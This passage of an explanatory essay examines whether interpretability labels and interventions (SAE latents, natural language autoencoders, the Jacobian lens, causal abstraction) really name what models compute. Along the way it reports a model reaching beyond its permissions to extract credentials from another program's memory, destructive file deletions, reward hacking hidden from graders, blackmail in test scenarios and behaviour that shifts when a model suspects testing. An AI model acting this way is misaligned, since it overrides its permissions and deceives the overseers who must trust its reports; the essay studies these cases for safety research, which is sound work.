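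A wrong label can get a nearly perfect score because the scoring procedure used ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5 percent. The label would almost always pass, even though it is wrong about 2001.

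Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labeled neurons affected the model's output. For a neuron labeled "years", they could take its value from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and insert it into "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. They found no single neuron that changed the output in this way. When they swapped the values of larger groups, neurons chosen by their labels mostly had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by how closely their activity followed the concept had much more effect, so the labels were a poor way to find the neurons that mattered for these tasks.

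Vague wording makes errors harder to notice. More than 30 percent of the 300,000 labels contain the phrase "related to". One is "mentions of pizza and related food items", and Huang and colleagues ask whether that covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza or both. A researcher can count this label as correct whether or not the neuron responds to mozzarella, because "related" can be read to include or exclude it. Huang and colleagues would prefer explanations in something more exact, such as a programming language.

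A low score can also result from a poor label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that the usual procedure mixes the quality of the label with the interpretability of the latent, and proposes measuring interpretability without writing a label. High scores can mislead too, since labels in random networks scored about as well as labels in trained ones.

### The coffee latent and the coffin

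SAE latents should be easier to name than neurons. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested this by repeating the main demonstrations of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 latents per layer. They first found a latent, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", that behaved as well as the Golden Gate Bridge latent. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese.

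Other latents had equally plausible labels and behaved quite differently:

| Label | What Ronge and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| references to coffee | responds to the token "coff", including in "coffin" |
| the word "Morocco" and related concepts | responds to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| exposure to hazards or influential experiences | also responds to "exposure" in photography |
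| drinks, particularly wine and coffee | responds after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not to "coffee" alone |
| climate change and its impacts | active on 96.7 percent of all tokens |

When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the "coff" latent and asked the model to continue a story about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent affected the output, so it wasn't an artifact like the mesosome, and only its name was wrong. The labelling model had probably seen mostly passages about coffee, which people write about far more often than coffins.

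Similar labels also failed to distinguish latents. Ronge and colleagues took five latents in one layer, all with labels about coffee, and wrote a list of ten words or phrases to suit each label. For three of the five lists, the latent that responded most was not the one with the matching label. Across the network, three latents had exactly the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words.

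Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so their results don't show how often labels fail. They also didn't have access to Anthropic's own latents, and a dictionary of 32,000 latents may contain more mixtures than one of 34 million. But their tests took little effort, and reading only the strongest passages for "references to coffee" would never lead someone to think of coffins. Anyone relying on a label for safety should run tests like these first.

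### Tools that answer in English

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a method that does away with the fixed dictionary and describes each activation in free text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe it as two language models that they train together. The *verbalizer* receives an activation x and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* reads only those paragraphs and produces an estimate x̂ of the original activation. Training makes the following loss small:

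loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

This is an autoencoder like an SAE, with English in place of the sparse code. To report how well it works, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare its error with the error from always guessing the mean activation x̄:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Their tools reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

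The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. In some early experiments, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. They prevented this by first training both models on examples written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model "must be thinking about" at the end of each one. Claude never saw the activations, so its descriptions were guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that these examples introduce unknown biases.

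Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation while describing it wrongly. Similarly, if a humoral physician writes "excess of phlegm" whenever drawn blood has a pale layer on top, a colleague who reads the note can work out what the blood looked like, even though the note's explanation is false.

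The text does carry information through its ordinary meaning, though. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. That is good evidence against a secret code in the choice or order of words, but a false statement could still be a useful clue for the reconstruction.

To measure accuracy, they ran the tool for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, divided its descriptions into separate claims and had another model check each claim against the text:

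| Type of claim | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | the text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Person or thing | the text mentions a figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | the text contains a certain quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims had some connection to the text. For instance, a description of a passage about Korean historical records might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting true claims also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this effect was too weak to identify which claims in a particular description were false.

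Anyone can check these claims by reading the text, but auditors want claims about what the model was thinking, which can't be checked that way. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately by whether it is true of the activation, instead of crediting a whole description for a good reconstruction. The subtitle of Anthropic's public summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which is a stronger claim than the accuracy figures support.

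### Checking the descriptions by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with other methods. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

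In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model a calculator rigged to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces how SAE latents influence an output, supported this account. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone, though someone who looked only for the word "deception" could have reported that it had.

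Checking whether a model has an unstated suspicion that it is being tested is harder. The researchers took 50 tokens from each response and flagged it as showing suspicion if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, no response stated a suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions, they flagged 2 of 50 responses, both from sessions about designing evaluations.

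The verbalizer's descriptions of the model as suspicious may have been guesses based on signs of test-like text in the activations. To check whether the descriptions reflected the model's own state, the researchers added a direction for "being tested" to the model's activations. Mentions of tests became more common on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting the direction made them rarer. This is evidence that the descriptions respond to something in the activations, but it doesn't show that mentioning tests 20 percent of the time means the model is 20 percent sure it is being tested.

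The most ambitious check used a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent using the verbalizer could identify the root cause of this behavior without access to the model's training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. But the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so it had already learned from the documents describing those flaws. Some of what it wrote could have come from what it had learned rather than from the activations.

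Experiments with secret words reduce this problem. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models that researchers had trained to hint at a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The verbalizers that described these models' activations came from the original models, before this training, so they had never learned the secret word. Their descriptions named it at 14 to 27 percent of positions. But the verbalizers might have guessed the word from the hints in the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by describing the difference between the activations of a trained model and those of its original. Subtracting should remove much of what both models take from the text, and the method still recovered the word for most of the models.

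So at least some of the wording comes from the network. But the researchers had planted an ordinary English word, so these tests can't show what a verbalizer would write about a category for which English has no word. Different tools also describe the same activation differently. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared a natural language autoencoder with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations. Answers based on the two tools' descriptions shared only a minority of their concepts. Both descriptions may have been true, but an auditor who used only one tool would have reached a different account from an auditor who used only the other.

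### Starting from false descriptions

Because the verbalizer learns its style from Claude's guesses, other researchers tested how much those guesses affect the final descriptions. They trained natural language autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only what Claude wrote for the first stage of training.

In the first experiment, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's guesses. The verbalizer learned to end every description with it. The main stage of training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 steps. The researchers point out that descriptions were limited to 150 tokens. A sentence that is always the same wastes space because it carries no information about the activation.

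In a second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list to Carthage's merchant networks. The share of descriptions that mentioned the city fell to 9 percent after 100 steps, 0.6 percent after 200, and 0.2 percent at the end. The remaining mentions showed no affection for Carthage, such as a reference to Carthage College.

For the third experiment, they asked Claude for statements that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. It usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the trained verbalizers' claims on 1,000 new texts, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text:

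| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the first stage | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained at the end | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The tool that started from false descriptions rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. The normal tool was not very accurate either, and the main stage of training made it worse.

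The researchers offer two explanations for how false descriptions can still allow good reconstructions. A few true pieces may be enough. Even the false descriptions usually identified the last token, and a tool trained to write only the paragraph about that token still explained 67 percent of the variance. Alternatively, the false claims may follow patterns that the reconstructor can learn. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about recipes and another about sports, the reconstructor could infer the topic from the kind of falsehood.

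The second possibility matters more for the question of who supplies the names. Training removed Carthage because it was useless, so a false idea could survive if it varied with the input and was therefore useful. Suppose Claude's guesses included the word "deception" for every passage that involved secrecy. The word would help the reconstructor recognise secrecy, so training would probably not remove it. Auditors would then read about deception even when a model was only keeping a surprise party secret.

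These experiments used a small, fairly old model and only 20,000 documents, a fifth of what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for the same model. The tool for Claude Opus 4.6 produced far more accurate claims, so the failure may be less severe in larger systems. But that tool explained less of the variance (61 percent) than the tools for Qwen, so variance explained is a poor measure of how far to trust the text.

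### A direction for every word

The *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026, gets its names from the network's own vocabulary. Instead of asking what an activation describes, it measures which words the activation tends to make the model write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains the procedure. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to an activation x in one layer would change the final layer's activations, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts, which gives a table of numbers J. The model already has another table, U, that turns its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens combines the two:

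scores = U(Jx)

Each row of UJ is a direction for one token. Adding more of the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later.

*J-Space* (2026) tried the lens on Gemma 3, a small Google model with 34 layers, using the unfinished sentence "the animal that spins webs has". The word "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The prompt doesn't contain the word "spider", and the model didn't need to write it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the number of legs in the answer from 8 to 6.

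The names here describe what a direction does to the output and don't depend on anyone reading sample passages, so they avoid the mistake that produced "references to coffee". But a person still has to interpret the list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a test scenario in which it could blackmail an executive, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "fake". The lens doesn't show how these words are connected, so the natural reading, that the model was weighing blackmail while suspecting a test, is the reader's inference.

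The researchers tested part of this reading by removing the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words. The share of responses that described the scenario as a test fell from 71 percent to 3 percent. That drop follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions that make the model produce such words. The change in behaviour is better evidence. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 responses before the removal and in 13 of 180 afterwards, which suggests that the directions had been named accurately enough to predict more than the words the model produces.

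*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the lens finds something significant in models but warns against reading too much into explanations devised after the results. Neel Nanda's commentary, one of several outside commentaries Anthropic published on the work, includes an independent replication of some findings on an open model.

### What a list of words leaves out

At any moment, about 25 of the lens's directions are active above chance. The researchers use the name *J-space* for the set of activations that a few of these directions can combine to form. The part of an activation that lies in J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of its variance. For activations recorded for a single concept, such as a sport, the median was only 6 to 7 percent. *J-Space* cautions that these are not percentages of the model's dimensions or of its information. Even this small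 share of the variance can have large effects. The researchers asked the model to name the item it was thinking of and replaced the J-space part of that concept's activation with another concept's. The new concept was then among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with only 5 percent when they swapped the rest of the activation instead.

The lens has one direction per token, so it has no single label for a concept like "prompt injection" (text planted to hijack a model). It lists "prompt" and "injection" separately, and the reader has to join them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of method to longer phrases. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates them. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and they don't know whether those are noise or concepts without a suitable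 name. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly unreadable.

A model can also use a category without the category's name appearing in the lens. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to predict the word, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" did appear while the model was reading the same passage. The model must have represented the grammar both times, but only the second question brought up the grammarian's term.

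A similar experiment with a Spanish passage shows that the version of a concept we name can be separate from the version the model uses to write. The researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French" and asked the model to name a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage. Its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they made the same swap but asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing good Spanish. An auditor who found "Spanish" with the lens and swapped it out would have changed what the model could report about the language, but not the language it wrote.

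The researchers say the same could happen with a harmful behaviour. If training had reinforced it until it was as automatic as writing in Spanish, the model might carry it out without any word that would reveal it appearing in the lens.

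## Does changing a feature and watching the result prove that it is real?

When researchers replaced the activation for "Spanish" with the one for "French" inside Claude, the model named a different author but kept writing in Spanish. They couldn't have learned this by reading the passages that activate a direction. Many researchers consider such experiments the best evidence that a feature is real, because if they change an activation and the output changes as predicted, the network must have responded to something they changed.

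Still, the change may have produced the result through a route that the network doesn't normally use, or for a reason that has little to do with the feature's name.

### Adding, removing and swapping

Researchers can add more of a direction d to an activation x or remove it, but adding a lot can push the activation far outside the range that ordinary text produces. Swapping along d instead replaces the amount of d in x with the amount in x′, the activation from a run on a different input, and leaves everything else alone:

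```
x + (d·x′ − d·x)d
```

The new amount is realistic because it comes from a real input, but perhaps no text would ever produce it together with the rest of x.

Researchers can also use swaps to test a whole explanation at once. Under *causal abstraction*, a network matches a simpler algorithm if swapping a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as swapping the corresponding part of the network's activation.

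For example, GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". A simple algorithm could do this by recording whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence, then excluding the name in that position. John came second here, but he comes first in "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to". If we insert the value "first" from this prompt while the algorithm processes the original one, it excludes Mary and answers "John". GPT-2 normally prefers the correct name in more than 99 percent of such prompts, so if the same swap inside the network makes it answer "John" too, the result strongly supports the explanation.

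Researchers usually don't know in advance which part of the activation to swap. A method called *distributed alignment search* uses training to adjust a direction until swaps along it have the desired effect as often as possible. The search selects directions by their effect, regardless of how they produce it.

### A route that the network does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a network with three internal units to show how this test can go wrong. The network copies its input to units 1 and 3, while unit 2 is always zero. The output is 0 times unit 1, plus 2 times unit 2, plus 1 times unit 3, so it always equals the input.

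| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with unit 3 swapped in from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, swapped along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps make the network behave as if its input had been 5, so they are equally successful if we judge only by the output. The first changes the unit that carries the number to the output. The second combines two units. One varies with the input but can't affect the output, and the other could affect the output but has the same value for every input.

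Makelov and colleagues then found something similar in GPT-2. Earlier researchers had traced how the model picks the right name, and one block in the eighth layer seemed to play no significant part in this. The block computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction inside this block, and for another in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every block adds its output. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100 percent leaves the model with no preference between the two names, and a larger reduction makes it prefer the wrong one.

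| What they swapped | Preference reduced by | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-picking components don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

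The direction in the block loses most of its effect without the part that the network does not use, while the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of it. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of result an interpretability illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to unit 3 of the small network, the genuine route, and it failed too. When they removed the part of its direction that the output weights cancel, the swap gave 1.8 instead of 5. They also argue that a swap that changes only 4.2 percent of answers has failed to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues count that result as significant because several components contribute to the answer, so one of them could matter without changing the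 answer on its own.

Wu and colleagues are right that failing this test doesn't prove a direction spurious. Makelov and colleagues note that, in the small network, a different choice of axes would make the suspect direction look like the genuine one. But two other results support their case about GPT-2. Swapping the whole block slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. They could also find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so finding one in the original block isn't evidence that the block had learned anything about names.

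The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. Researchers can edit one layer of a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but this doesn't show that the layer stored the tower's location, because such edits also work in layers that apparently don't store the fact. Makelov and colleagues found that, in a range of layers, these edits closely resemble an intervention along a single direction, whose effect almost vanishes without the part of the direction that the network ignores. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that even if two models agree under every corresponding intervention, this doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

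### Matching any network to any algorithm

Swapping along a direction assumes that the network represents the variable linearly. To drop that assumption, researchers can transform the whole activation with a reversible function, called an *alignment map*, swap some of the resulting numbers and then transform it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this function can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets these conditions:

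- The possible inputs can form a numbered list, as all possible texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to correspond to the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions explain most of the result. Because the activation fully identifies the input, a complicated enough function can recover the input, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and choose an activation that makes the network produce that answer. The function then carries out the algorithm itself, much as the mind-reader who knew German was the one recognising the verbs.

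A proof that such a function exists doesn't mean that researchers would find it by training, so Sutter and colleagues tested that. In one task, a small network had to determine whether two comparisons had the same result. With the most complicated maps, an algorithm for this task agreed with an untrained network on more than 80 percent of swaps. The researchers also tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of picking the right name. Agreement was close to 100 percent for untrained models of every size, even though the theorem doesn't cover these models because they can't do the task.

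Some matches failed. One algorithm for the comparison task stayed at about 50 percent with every map the researchers tried, which they attribute to the maps' limited capacity. In a further test on names, the maps failed on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training.

As the largest Pythia model learned the naming task, its agreement with the algorithm under a linear map rose roughly in step with its accuracy, while a complicated map reached nearly perfect agreement from the start. Linear maps therefore seem more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. Agreement under a linear map also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map may have been solving part of the task itself. Researchers who require linear maps could miss variables that the network represents in other ways, but if they allow any map, a match is no longer evidence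 of anything. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and it repeats the old argument about how powerful a probe should be.

Some of the same researchers have since found that linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, begin with a thought experiment in which they add one neuron to an ordinary English language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but isn't connected to anything later in the model. The model also has a direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. A map can combine the two, so that swapping "woman" into "The man next to the counter" makes the model continue with "are". The form of the verb then appears to depend on the subject's gender.

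In this example, an ordinary run would expose the mistake, because the model continues with "is" after both "man" and "woman". That check would not distinguish between two methods of adding numbers, because both give the same sums. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report finding such "parasite features" in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These features differ from the illusion in GPT-2 because both halves can be active in ordinary use. One half distinguishes the inputs and the other controls the output, but the network doesn't connect them.

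### When more and less have the same effect

An intervention can affect a network through its normal pathways without establishing that the feature's label is correct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which an early version of the model had to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user objected that it had managed to do this before, the model searched for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from another running program's memory. An SAE latent labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model proposed reading that memory.

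Anthropic's researchers then replayed the session, adding or subtracting different amounts of the latent's direction. When they subtracted it, the model searched for credentials less often and pursued the task by ordinary means. When they added a moderate amount, the model also searched less often, because it more often declared the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount made bad behaviour more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

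The blog Astral Codex Ten reports instead that blocking the features for security risks and unsafe code made the model even more aggressive. But Anthropic found that suppressing the "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced the search for credentials. The blog's explanation, that the model uses such features to recognise a risk and hold back, does fit the refusals that followed when researchers added the feature's direction.

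Anthropic suggests that latents like this one represent both a forbidden action and disapproval of it, so that a little of the direction evokes the action while a lot triggers a refusal. The ten emotion directions most similar to the latent were all negative, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", which supports this interpretation. But those three each had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the latent, so each accounts for less than 2 percent of its squared length.

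The dual role is a reasonable guess, but Anthropic proposed it after seeing the results. The label "unsafe and risky code" would have seemed to fit equally well if the model had taken more risks, fewer risks, or first more and then fewer. Researchers could test the guess by trying to remove the disapproval from the direction while keeping the rest. If the guess is right, adding what remains should increase the search for credentials without causing refusals.

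Even a label that correctly predicts a latent's effect may not stay accurate. Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents often changed during the later stages of training. A latent's effect depends on how the rest of the network responds to it, so researchers need to repeat their interventions when a developer trains the model further.

### Directions made from emotion words

In the Mythos experiments, researchers found a latent and then labeled it, but it is also possible to start with words and derive directions from them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character experiences that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the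 emotions. They also removed directions along which the activations for emotionally neutral text vary a lot. This gave them one direction per word. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

The directions respond to more than emotional vocabulary. Prompts about good news activated the "happy" and "proud" directions without using either word. When the researchers changed only the number of milligrams in a user's message about taking a painkiller, the activations along the emotion directions changed too.

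To test whether the directions influence the model, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. Activities that activated "blissful" tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74). The researchers then added each of 35 emotion directions to the model's activations while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model was equally likely to choose either of two activities, raising one by 212 points would make the model choose it about 77 percent of the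 time.

Across the 35 directions, the correlation measured beforehand closely predicted the size of the effect (r = 0.85). Correct predictions for a whole set of directions are much better evidence than one striking example. They suggest that the model uses something these directions measure, but they don't establish that it has 35 separate categories. The results could look much the same if each direction partly measured a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant. A better test of the categories would be to predict different effects for equally unpleasant emotions, such as fear and anger, and compare the results.

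People chose the list of words, and the procedure would produce a direction for almost any word that the model can write stories about. Sofroniew and colleagues say that similar methods could extract many other concepts, and they don't claim a special status for emotions. If they had asked for stories about sanguine, choleric, melancholic and phlegmatic characters instead, they would have got four directions, and adding the "choleric" one would probably have made the model write more irritably. That would show that the model can distinguish such characters, which it could have learned from books, but not that it sorts people into four temperaments when nobody asks it to.

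The emotion directions had unexpected effects in an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and had it continue from just before that point. Adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" direction made the model more likely to do damage. Adding directions for frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" made it less likely to. The model also stopped to think less often with the positive emotions and more often with the others. In sessions without intervention, the positive directions tended to be more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought.

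When what researchers observe matches what they can cause, they have good evidence that the model uses these directions. But most people would have expected a "peaceful" model to do less damage, and they would have predicted the results better from a label such as "nothing here needs checking". Researchers could test the two labels on stories about people who calmly inspect a parachute or proofread a contract. The direction should be active in those stories if it represents peacefulness, but not if it represents a lack of anything to check.

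### Making interventions harder to pass

Researchers can guard against flexible maps by restricting the allowed maps before they see the results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists also commonly use linear maps, although some think these are too permissive and others think they are needlessly restrictive. It reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model represented a causal variable non-linearly. That is a reason to try linear maps first, but parasite features can pass even tests that allow only linear maps.

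Researchers could test a label better by making predictions before the experiment. For "unsafe and risky code", they could have written down whether adding the direction should make the model search for credentials more or less often, and roughly how strongly they would have to add it before the model began refusing. They could also have listed what should stay the same, as most of the model's other token predictions did when Gurnee and colleagues removed the character-counting curve.

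A comparison with random directions shows whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Anthropic used a stricter comparison when it suppressed directions for awareness of being tested. Its control directions came from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving, so they represented differences that occur in real text. Suppressing the test-awareness directions moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model, while the controls had smaller or no clear effects. This rules out general disruption as the main cause, but the directions could still represent something other than test awareness. To check that, researchers need a control direction for the alternative concept, such as one for fiction when they are testing a direction labelled "deception".

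Testing on new inputs revealed the problem with the complicated maps, which failed on unfamiliar names, but it doesn't reveal every mistake. Makelov and colleagues tested their misleading direction on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording, and it still had its effect because the unused route was available in those sentences too.

Their best check examined the steps before and after the intervention. For the direction in the residual stream, they identified the components that write to it and calculated which direction most affects the components that choose between the names. They did this without using the direction found by the search, yet the calculated direction and the found one had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for typical unrelated directions. This is strong evidence that the swap worked through the mechanism the model normally uses. They could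 make the comparison because other researchers had already worked out, component by component, how a small model does one simple task.

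## Have these methods found categories that the researchers did not already have?

If interpretability methods only projected researchers' own concepts onto networks, the results would never surprise them. But artifacts can be surprising too. Mesosomes, which nobody had expected to find in bacteria, turned out to be artifacts. So an unexpected category is evidence about the network only if it also passes tests that an artifact would fail. The clearest cases come from networks small enough for researchers to trace the whole computation.

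### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network of the same general type as a language model to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 5 + 9 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. Their clock had 113 positions. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in its input indicated that 6 comes after 5. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and memorised them quickly. It took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the other pairs right too.

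A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network turns the numbers into angles and adds them by rotating. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. They add up to 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, or 2 o'clock.

The network stores each angle as a point on a circle, with a cosine and a sine as its coordinates. It gets the coordinates of the sum from two formulas taught in school trigonometry:

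cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 5 and 9, the points are (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 60 degrees.

The network then scores every possible answer by cos(A + B − C), where C is the answer's angle. The score is 1 when C matches A + B. With 113 positions on a single circle, neighbouring answers would be about 3 degrees apart, and the cosine of 3 degrees is 0.999, so the right answer would score barely higher than its neighbours. The network avoids this by using five circles at once, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions apart, respectively. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer next to it about −2, because numbers that are close together on one circle are far apart on others.

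The evidence for this account is unusually complete. The numbers that the network assigns to its inputs could have contained waves of 56 frequencies, but only six were strong, and later parts of the network used five of those. The weights that turn neurons into answers consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at the same five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five from the outputs, the errors grew sharply, and when they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 percent. Removing the ten matching directions from the neurons' activations made the network do worse than random guessing.

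Researchers found only a handful of sines and cosines, which is some evidence that they did not supply these waves themselves. Any list of numbers can be written as a sum of waves, but an arbitrary list needs nearly all the possible ones. The same tool gave messy results for modular multiplication because researchers used waves suited to addition, as *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows. They had concluded from those results that networks multiply in some less intelligible way.

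A clock with seven positions illustrates the trick. If we start at 1 and keep multiplying by 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, we get 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. If we number these places from 0 to 5, we can multiply 6 by 4 by adding their places, 3 and 4, to get 7. Since there are only six places, 7 wraps around to place 1, which holds the number 3. This matches the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. A network can therefore multiply by rotating too, if it arranges the numbers around the circle in this order. When the waves follow this order, only a few are strong, and we can read the computation.

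Other networks add by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) altered the part of the network that can multiply information from the two numbers. The altered network still put its numbers on circles, but it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 5 and 9 lies at 210 degrees, as does the point halfway between 6 and 8. The point for 1 and 1 lies in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 on the clock fall on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

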